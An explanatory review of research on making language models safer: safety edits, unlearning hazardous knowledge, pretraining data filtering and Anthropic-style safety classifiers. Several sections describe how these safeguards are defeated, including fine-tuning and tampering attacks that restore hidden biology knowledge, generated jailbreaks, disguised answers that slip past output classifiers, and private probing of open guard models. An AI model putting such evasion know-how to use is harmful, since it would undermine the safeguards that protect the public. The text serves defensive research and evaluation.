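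Edits can still work well on some models. Two human annotators counted 88 unsafe answers out of 100 from the original Qwen2-7B, 29 after editing with FT-M and 3 with DINM. The sample is large enough to show that DINM had a big effect, but the true rate of unsafe answers after the edit could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

The annotators checked the automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and agreed with it in at least 95% of cases. However, they checked only answers from Qwen2-7B, which the researchers chose because it was the least repetitive model, so the check is weak evidence about how the judge rates incoherent text. A separate program looked for repetition but was designed to flag only extreme cases. Other kinds of nonsense could still pass as safe, so the failure counts for the less stable models are probably too low.

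Tests of fact editing have a similar measurement problem. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that success rates of about 96% in the usual tests fell to 38.5% under more realistic conditions. The usual tests give the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it generates each new one, and they cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so they miss cases where the model would go on to repeat or contradict itself. When Llama 2 7B Chat wrote freely and another language model graded the result, FT-M's score on the paper's new question set fell from 100% to 61.1%. The score for GRACE, which stores edits in added parameters, fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, mainly because its edited models followed correct answers with false statements.

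An edited model can give a fluent, correct answer by relying on a shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that a model edited with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, produced the new fact in 86.0% of cases on one data set but was only 31.2% accurate at judging statements about the same facts. A safety edit could similarly teach a model to refuse whenever a certain phrase appears, as FT-L seems to have done in Llama.

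### Several edits in the same model

Dong and colleagues also tested how edits accumulate in one model. They applied DINM to ten harmful prompts from SafeEdit, one after another, keeping the earlier edits, and tested the model on all ten prompts after each edit. If the edits combined well, the number of failures would fall steadily.

It did so only in Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became increasingly repetitive. Ministral-8B stayed fluent, but its edits seemed to interfere with one another, and unsafe answers became more common. Even Qwen2-7B, the most stable model in the earlier tests, improved only up to eight edits and then worsened. Its early improvement extended to prompts the researchers had not yet used for an edit.

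The test used only ten prompts, so one answer changes the failure rate by ten percentage points. The researchers also tried only one order of edits. They argue that a robust method should not depend on the order, which is fair for the general conclusion, since five of the six models got worse at some point. But the limit of eight edits for Qwen2-7B could easily change with different prompts or a different order.

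Larger experiments with facts also support this. After 1,000 consecutive edits, the methods Yang and colleagues tested succeeded on only about 10% of questions. One reason may be that each edit changes more of the matrix than it needs to. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed 20% of the numbers in the matrix by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, that share rose to 72.8%.

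### Other languages

A safety edit made in English also needs to work in other languages. Dong and colleagues translated their 100 items into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. In one experiment, they edited and tested each model in the same language. In another, they edited in English and tested in the eight other languages.

DINM worked consistently across languages only in Qwen2-7B. In the other models it was much less effective, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and in some languages it made Ministral less safe. Edits in English mostly failed to carry over to other languages, except for DINM in Qwen2-7B. In that case, an English edit reduced unsafe answers to Chinese prompts from 90 to 2 out of 100 by the annotators' count, about the same as an edit made in Chinese.

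The paper describes FT-M edits as transferring little between languages, but one of its results doesn't fit this description. On Chinese prompts, Qwen2-7B gave 82 unsafe answers after FT-M edits in Chinese and only 41 after edits in English. The English edits evidently did transfer, and the Chinese ones barely worked. The paper doesn't explain this result.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) proposes an edit to a small number of weights that moves the activations for harmful requests in rarer languages toward those that lead to safe behaviour in English. A constraint is meant to keep the edit from affecting ordinary requests. The paper argues that simple steering vectors often fail in these languages because, for many of them, the model does not use the same internal directions as it does for English.

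### Damage to ordinary abilities

Gu and colleagues tested how editing facts in a model affects its performance on eight unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, dialogue and summarisation. They used four editing methods on three models of up to seven billion parameters. Performance generally fell as the number of edits grew, whether they applied the edits one by one or in a batch. A single edit with KN, which changes individual neurons, reduced LLaMA-1's scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero.

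Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the other changes to zero. Keeping the top 40% of changes preserved more than 94% of the edit's effect and protected performance on most of the tasks they tested. Performance on sentiment analysis still fell, and they leave open whether RECT would work for larger numbers of edits.

The most direct evidence on safety edits comes from Lu and colleagues, who gave edited and original models the same harmless instructions and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, out of 100. After DINM, Llama 3 8B scored 3.9, Llama 2 7B 13.6 and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B 66.2. The measure is strict because it penalises any change in content, even a harmless one, but a score of 3.9 means the model had practically stopped giving its former answers.

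Llama 3's scores on standard ability tests fell only slightly after the edit, from 64.8 to 63.0 on trivia questions and from 25.8 to 25.2 on summarisation. It also gave safe answers to 99.4% of the harmful prompts in the generalisation tests, so a developer who looked only at safety, trivia and summarisation would have considered this edit a success. According to Lu and colleagues, harmless instructions are a better test than standard ability tests because they more closely resemble the prompts used in the edit.

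Their own method, ToxEdit, uses a probe to send only suspicious prompts through the edited matrix. It raised the similarity scores to between 94.6 and 98.0 and produced safe answers in about 98% of the generalisation tests. When the researchers removed the probe from Llama 3 and sent every prompt through the edited matrix, the similarity score fell to 6.7. ToxEdit's edit is thus about as damaging as DINM's, and the improvement comes from the probe keeping harmless prompts away from it.

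This makes ToxEdit only as selective as its probe. Lu and colleagues trained the probe on SafeEdit's training set and tested it on prompts from the same benchmark. When they trained the probe on other data, the model still responded safely to nearly all harmful prompts, but its score on harmless instructions dropped to about 65. Real users' requests may differ from the training data even more.

### Does it help to know where a behaviour is stored?

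Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that an edit works best where the model stores the fact or behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J could recall correctly. For each fact, they used the tracing method behind ROME to measure how much different layers contributed to the right answer. They then applied ROME at various layers and compared the results.

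Tracing was almost useless for predicting where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that ROME worked almost everywhere. At every layer tested except the last, it achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the results were similar for other editing methods, other measures of success, and edits meant to erase a fact instead of replacing it.

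Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing may correctly locate a fact without finding the best place to change it.

Wang and colleagues got much worse results from editing random layers than from editing the layers DINM's search selected, but in each model the search selected the same layer for most or all prompts. Their experiment shows that some layers suit the method better than others, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. It does not establish that searching anew for each prompt is better than always editing one well-chosen layer.

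Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed the doubts about tracing but defended another form of localisation. Tracing measures only how each component affects the final answer, so they argue that it tends to pick out the parts that turn stored information into words, and editing those parts can leave the information itself in place. They looked instead for the layers where the model first retrieves the information. For facts about athletes, they trained probes on each layer to predict the person's sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

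They fine-tuned only those layers in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. The edits carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits guided by tracing or edits to the whole model, and the old answers were harder to bring back through retraining.

Researchers normally can't check whether a method has found the right weights, because they don't know which ones those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location in advance. They trained models of one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. Most of each model's weights were eligible for this training, but each group of records could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of them. They then used three unlearning methods to remove some of the records, and scored whether each method changed the right weights more than the others, with 0.5 being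 chance and 1 being perfect.

None of the three methods did much better than chance at finding the correct locations in the smaller model. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a method that was given the locations scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the invented people's email addresses almost as well as the informed method, though it reduced the model's general ability somewhat more. Knowing the locations helped more when the researchers tried to recover the addresses through further training, because the informed method then leaked the least. SimNPO resisted this recovery equally well for phone numbers and driving licences.

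Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary models may not store information so locally. All three studies also concern facts, whereas refusing harmful requests is a much broader behaviour. For now, the results suggest that an edit can stop an answer without changing the weights that store the information, and that locating those weights accurately matters more for making the change last than for stopping the answer.

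### Larger models

Wang et al., Dong et al. and Lu et al. all worked with models of seven or eight billion parameters. There seems to be no published test of a safety edit on a model comparable to the most capable current systems, though a little-known one may exist, and a company could have run such tests privately.

Small models are enough to expose a faulty measure, because a classifier that accepts gibberish from a small model will also accept it from a large one. But they are a poor guide to how often a large model would produce gibberish after an edit. A single matrix usually makes up less of a larger model, so changing it might do less damage, though it might also have less effect on whether the model refuses.

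Results do not carry over reliably from one small model to another. Qwen2-7B tolerated DINM best, while the newer Qwen3-8B became repetitive after a few edits. In the generalisation tests, DINM produced 96.8% safe answers in the version of Mistral 7B that Wang and colleagues used and 74.0% in the instruction-tuned version that Lu and colleagues used. A developer would therefore have to test an edit on the exact model it is meant for. Outside researchers can do this only for open-weight models, and Lu and colleagues say they did not try larger ones because their computing resources were limited.

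## Can an edit remove dangerous knowledge, or only hide it?

Edits such as DINM change how a model responds to harmful requests. But some information, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, is dangerous in itself, and a developer may not want the model to contain it at all.

An edit might do one of three things to dangerous information. It can stop the model from stating the information but leave it in place, so that anyone who gets past the refusal can use it. It can make the information hard to reach, so that even a model that tries to answer produces nothing useful. Or it can erase the information, so that anyone who wants it back must teach it to the model again. An ordinary test can't distinguish these cases, because the model fails to give the answer in all three.

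Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure exactly. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. It began in 1948, but suppose it had begun in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning erases the fact, the final parameters should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols:

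I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the parameters after training, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers test for erasure indirectly, by trying to recover the knowledge.

### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

Much of this research measures dangerous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. To check that the public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, the researchers tested two models on 122 biology questions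 they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

The same team developed an unlearning method that became known as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It fine-tunes the model on a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text, and reduces this loss:

loss = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

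h(x) is the activation that the model being edited produces for text x at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the original model's activation for the same text. u is a fixed random direction, and c is a large number. The left-hand term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a long vector that means nothing to the later layers. The right-hand term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were, and α sets how much this counts. Li and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at one layer and change only that layer and the two before it, which makes the method a targeted edit.

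An early version, called CUT, took its direction from a pair of prompts instead of choosing it at random. One prompt called the model a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism and the other called it an expert, and training pushed the activations for hazardous text along the difference between the resulting activations. This reduced Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. On a broad test of general knowledge, accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Most of that loss was in neighbouring subjects, because the edit also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain set came from Wikipedia, so it provided little information for separating ordinary virology from hazardous virology.

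Li and colleagues took two further results as signs that the method does more than mask the knowledge. Probes trained on the edited model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer produced gibberish after 2,500 steps on the edited model, but succeeded in fewer than 50 on the original. However, the search covered just one question from each of two subjects. Probes are also a weak test because the method is designed to scramble the activations they read. The information could still be in the parameters.

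### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU's approach from hazardous knowledge to harmful answers in general. They found that RMU's random target needs careful tuning of c, and that no particular target is necessary. Their method, representation rerouting, only requires the new activations for harmful text to differ in direction from the original ones:

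rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h(x_harmful), h₀(x_harmful)))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, if the original activation is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the rerouting loss is 0.6. If the new activation is (0, 5), the loss is zero and training doesn't push it further. A retain loss measures how far the activations for ordinary text have moved, much as in RMU. At the start of training all the weight is on the rerouting loss, and by the end the two losses count equally. The changes go into low-rank adapters.

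A model with good refusal training rarely produces the harmful activations that the method needs to reroute. Zou and colleagues therefore trained on harmful answers with the requests removed. They also added refusals to the retain set so that Llama 3 would keep refusing as before.

Rerouting the activations linked to harmful answers cut the average share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B complied with from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions, nine of them different kinds of attack. The model's scores on general tests hardly changed. The method makes harmful answers hard to produce by any route that passes through the rerouted activations, but this doesn't show that the knowledge behind those answers is gone.

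### Attempts to recover the knowledge

Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell whether unlearning erases knowledge or only hides it. They took sets of facts where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and split each set into five groups. After making the model unlearn all five groups, they retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group returned, the model must still have held those facts, because the retraining could not have taught them.

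They applied RMU and two other methods to Llama 3 8B, and considered only edits that reduced accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same further training:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

For facts that the model had learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on other subjects dropped to 25%, further training still brought back most of the dates.

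The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed below 35% for two of the three methods, but not for RMU. Facts added by fine-tuning may be stored more superficially and be easier to remove. If so, studies that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will overstate how durable unlearning is. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one set of invented facts.

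The test can prove that knowledge was hidden but not that it is gone, because an edit could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and uncovering some facts might then not uncover the rest. The researchers checked a milder version of this by training a model to hide certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. The model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and further training quickly raised it to 83%. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some problems naturally helps with others.

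In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight removal methods to Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover the biology knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which alter the model's activations or parameters. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and for four of the methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and other text well. TAR trains the model against simulated tampering.

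| | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting resisted prompts very well but failed almost completely against tampering. Only TAR resisted both, but its conversation score shows that the edited model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance was of little use. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

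How strongly a recovery suggests that the knowledge was only hidden depends on the text used for the further training. Text from the same field could teach the model some of the missing facts, although 128 examples can't teach much. Unrelated text can't teach those facts, yet *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites work in which fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. This result is hard to explain unless the knowledge was still in the model after the edit.

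Researchers have since tried to make unlearning more durable. According to the same survey, one common method leaves the parameters at a point where even small changes undo the unlearning, but training can instead search for a flatter region where small changes matter less. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods, including some meant to resist retraining, and found that none prevented a model from relearning WMDP's biology material once the attacker tried enough learning rates. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a newer method of this kind but warns developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee.

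### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

Hiding dangerous knowledge may be enough when a company runs the model on its own machines, because users can't alter the parameters or remove the classifiers. Li and colleagues had such models in mind. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the company can apply unlearning again before deploying the new version. It can also offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers.

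Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning need somebody in control of the fine-tuning. These defences don't work once anyone can download the parameters, so the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on whatever protection it built in before release.

Hossain and colleagues tested how long such protection lasts in 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including circuit breakers. The tests measured whether the models still refused harmful requests, not whether they lacked dangerous knowledge. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing general ability by more than 10%. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it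 was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. In a smaller test, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone seems to offer no protection.

Some defences helped against weaker attacks. With careful tuning, one reduced Qwen3 8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker used few training steps and mostly harmless data. No defence tested in this way brought the score below 0.82 against full-strength fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while independent testers have confirmed only several hundred.

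### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Unlearning may be easy to reverse because it starts from parameters that already hold the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with small models. They trained one on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

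Two models can behave alike even if their parameters hold different knowledge. To address this, Lee and colleagues propose unlearning first and then using distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Those outputs no longer show the dangerous knowledge, so the new model has little chance to learn it.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

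θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the model starts afresh. Larger values of α made the model harder to retrain on the unwanted text but required more computing. At the strongest setting, the model was as hard to retrain as one that had never seen that text. Reaching this result took 60–80% of the computing that full retraining would take and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

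These results come from small models with clearly separate skills, such as two languages, and from attacks of up to 500 training steps. The method also slowed relearning on WMDP in a two-billion-parameter Google model, but general knowledge scores fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training. Unlearning beforehand would add little cost for a company that already distils large models into cheaper ones, but for others the whole process would cost about as much as training a new model.

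### Leaving the text out of pre-training

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They used a language model to help compile a list of terms from 24,453 scientific papers. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In the last phase of training, they used a milder filter that passed such documents to a classifier and kept the harmless ones. Running this classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

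Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing any options. The filtered models did no better than chance in the test without options. They showed no loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, over ten times as much as models with circuit breakers or similar protection. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not restore any biology knowledge to the filtered models. This is what we would expect if circuit breakers hide knowledge and filtering keeps models from learning it.

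O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a person who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They argue that good training text would be harder to obtain because building a truly dangerous collection takes expertise. They also ran all the attacks themselves, and a different attack might succeed sooner.

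Filtering looks much weaker in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). Glarou and Jaggi removed medical text from the training data of models with up to one billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They measured how much medical text each filtered model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens.

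That is a tiny fraction of the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment, but the tests measure different things. A model may get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning the specific facts needed to answer WMDP questions. The models were also much smaller. Still, the gap shows that a figure for how much retraining a filtered model can withstand is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

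Glarou and Jaggi's method adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. With RMU applied after filtered pre-training, it needed only 1.5 times as many. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, starting from threefold in the smallest model. However, even the largest model was far smaller than current commercial systems. The results support a suggestion in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that protection against tampering might last longer if developers built it in during pre-training.

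*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering of their training data. The training data for Evo 2, a biological model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

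### What a filtered model can still do

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts and put the relevant one in each prompt. The filtered models answered well, because filtering had not affected their ability to read and reason. Circuit breakers stopped models from using the abstract, so the two methods protect against different things. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract, no combination of defences worked.

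The same problem arises when a model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with access to the search tool could find the material without the model's help. This is a fair point about simple facts, but a weaker one about material that a novice could find and not understand.

Filtering also seems to work poorly against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic text, and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires exact information from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be insulting or comply with a harmful request without them. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than missing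 ones, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

A model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage for a company that runs the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the company could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user, such as a vaccine researcher, needs it.

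## How is a safety classifier built, and what do its false alarms cost?

Unlike unlearning, circuit breakers and filtered training data, a classifier leaves the model unchanged. It has to recognise harmful requests even in new wordings, while rarely blocking harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes in detail one such design from Anthropic, which deals with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

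### From written rules to training examples

Building a safety classifier begins with a classifier constitution, a set of plain-language rules that define harmful and permitted content. The published example is about chemical weapons. Its harmful category covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also covers evading export controls and suppliers' checks.

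The permitted part is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, medicines and school experiments. It also includes serious harms unrelated to chemistry, such as forging identity papers or writing ransomware, which this classifier should let through, presumably because other safeguards deal with them. Some entries use words from the harmful rules for innocent purposes, such as scaling up farm production, purifying natural gas or increasing one's concentration at work. With such cases in the training data, reacting to single words does little to improve the classifier's accuracy. Xue and colleagues found that fault in refusal training.

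Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers became less robust without the permitted rules, which describe what to let through. This is probably because a classifier trained without examples of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones flags too many of them. The operator then has to raise the threshold to keep false positives down, and more attacks get past.

Next, the researchers turned the rules into examples using a "helpful-only" language model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. It wrote requests for each category in the constitution, then both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model removed any refusals, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier that refusals are harmful.

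These examples are too uniform to prepare a classifier for real attackers, so Sharma and colleagues varied them. They translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the system prompts around them, applied known jailbreaks, and combined several of these changes. They also gave a model descriptions of known kinds of attack and had it write new attacks, including some that ran over a long conversation. Adding weak attacks could make the classifier worse, so they recommend first checking that each attack works on an unguarded model.

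Finally, they added a large pool of ordinary, harmless text. They bought this from contractors and did not use customers' conversations.

This process can turn a new rule into thousands of examples without anybody labelling them by hand. At a fixed false positive rate, detection improved with the amount of training data, the variety of transformations and the size of the classifier.

### Stopping an answer partway

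The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to read a prompt and output its classification as the next token. It must also block prompts that ask for an encoded answer, or for an answer in any other form that a reader could not understand without the prompt, because the output classifier receives only the answer and might not recognise it as harmful.

The output classifier's task is harder because chat assistants show their answers as they write them, so a classifier that waited for the full answer would act after the user had read it. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a small layer that estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once this estimate passes the threshold.

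They trained this classifier by reducing the following loss:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the answer is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. Summing it over all tokens penalises a classifier that detects harm only in the last sentence. The other term helps the classifier retain its ability to predict text, and λ sets that term's weight.

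The estimate needs one adjustment, because stopping is final. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The system stops at the second token, so the lower third score comes too late to matter. To reflect this, training should use the highest score so far, which is 0.7 for both the second and the third token. But then only the highest-scoring token affects the parameters, which can make training unstable. The researchers' solution was to move gradually from one kind of score to the other:

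pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The score at token t is sₜ, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A classifier can recognise a harmful answer and still stop it too late. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers that a guarded model had given to attacks. The system blocked 96.7% of them. For each answer blocked by the output classifier, they cut the text off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, and had a language model judge the text up to that point. In 117 cases (1.17% of the attempts), the user would already have seen something harmful.

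The software around the classifier also has to work. In an earlier trial, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Choosing the thresholds

The system has one threshold for prompts and another for answers. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. The limit was 5% for single questions from the same collection. The researchers also allowed an increase of up to five percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

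The researchers put robustness first in a prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then expanded the permitted rules, reset the thresholds and added more varied training data. A version with the prototype's constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic. A version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, the figure most later work cites. In automated tests with attacks that differed from the training data, it blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training.

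The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The figure is also an average over all subjects, and the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

The other well-known figure, 23.7% extra computing, is an estimate based on Anthropic's model prices. In a sample of real traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so nearly all the extra computing comes from the input classifier reading long inputs. The researchers had already reduced this extra computing by building both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the classifiers guarded.

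Cunningham and colleagues, who built the successor system, wrote that these two figures "limited the deployment viability" of the original. They used probes and a cascade to lower both.

### Judging an answer with or without its prompt

An input classifier can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the model will answer. An attacker can also spread a harmful request over a long prompt so that no single part looks suspicious.

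An output classifier avoids that problem because it evaluates what the model wrote, however the user asked for it. But the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. "Heat the second one gently, then add the third" could be part of a custard recipe or, if the prompt listed restricted chemicals, a weapon recipe. A classifier given only the answer cannot distinguish the two. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers exploited this weakness by getting the model to disguise its answers.

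Their exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes. Scoring the answer also helps against requests hidden in pieces, because the model often has to put the pieces together to answer. The researchers found that their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too, so they didn't need a new kind of training.

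In tests, human attackers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier about half as often per attempt as in the older pair of classifiers. The exchange classifier used more compute because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers as well as the prompts, while the older pair it was compared with used a smaller model for the answers.

### Classifiers that read a policy

Anthropic's classifiers learn their rules in training, so to change a rule, the company has to generate new examples, retrain the classifier and test it again. An operator can avoid this by giving a general language model a written policy along with the text to judge. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, reasoning about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a verdict. A film forum that wants to remove spoilers can write a paragraph describing them and start at once, without collecting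 examples.

Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches, but used an ordinary chat model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of one specialised for reading policies. They prompted it to classify in three ways: answering directly, reasoning first, and answering after seeing 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these, refused fewer real conversations and cost less to run, although they were built from a smaller model.

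Reasoning accounts for part of the compute used. The prompted classifiers that reasoned first wrote about 233 tokens on each prompt and 250 on each answer, which together is about four-fifths of the length of the average answer they checked.

The comparison favours the trained classifier in some ways. The rules were narrow and didn't change during the test, and the researchers had a large budget for generating examples. The prompted model was a general assistant from 2024, and a newer model built to apply written policies might do considerably better. Still, the result supports training a classifier for a fixed, high-stakes subject with heavy traffic and persistent attackers, and using a model that reads a written policy for rules that change often or that only a few people need. Sharma and colleagues started with prompted classifiers but came to prefer trained ones, and one reason they give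 is that they could correct a weakness by adding examples of it.

Most companies that build products on language models cannot train a classifier on this scale, but many can use an open guard model, a classifier that anyone can download and use with any chat model. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, is an early example. It is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and to name the category of harm. The list of categories is part of its prompt, so an operator can edit the list without retraining. Llama Guard therefore falls between a classifier with built-in rules and a policy reader. Meta later released a version for conversations about images.

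An attacker can download the same open guard model an operator uses and test prompts on it privately until one passes, so the operator never sees the failed attempts. When a classifier runs only on a company's own machines, the company has a record of every attempt.

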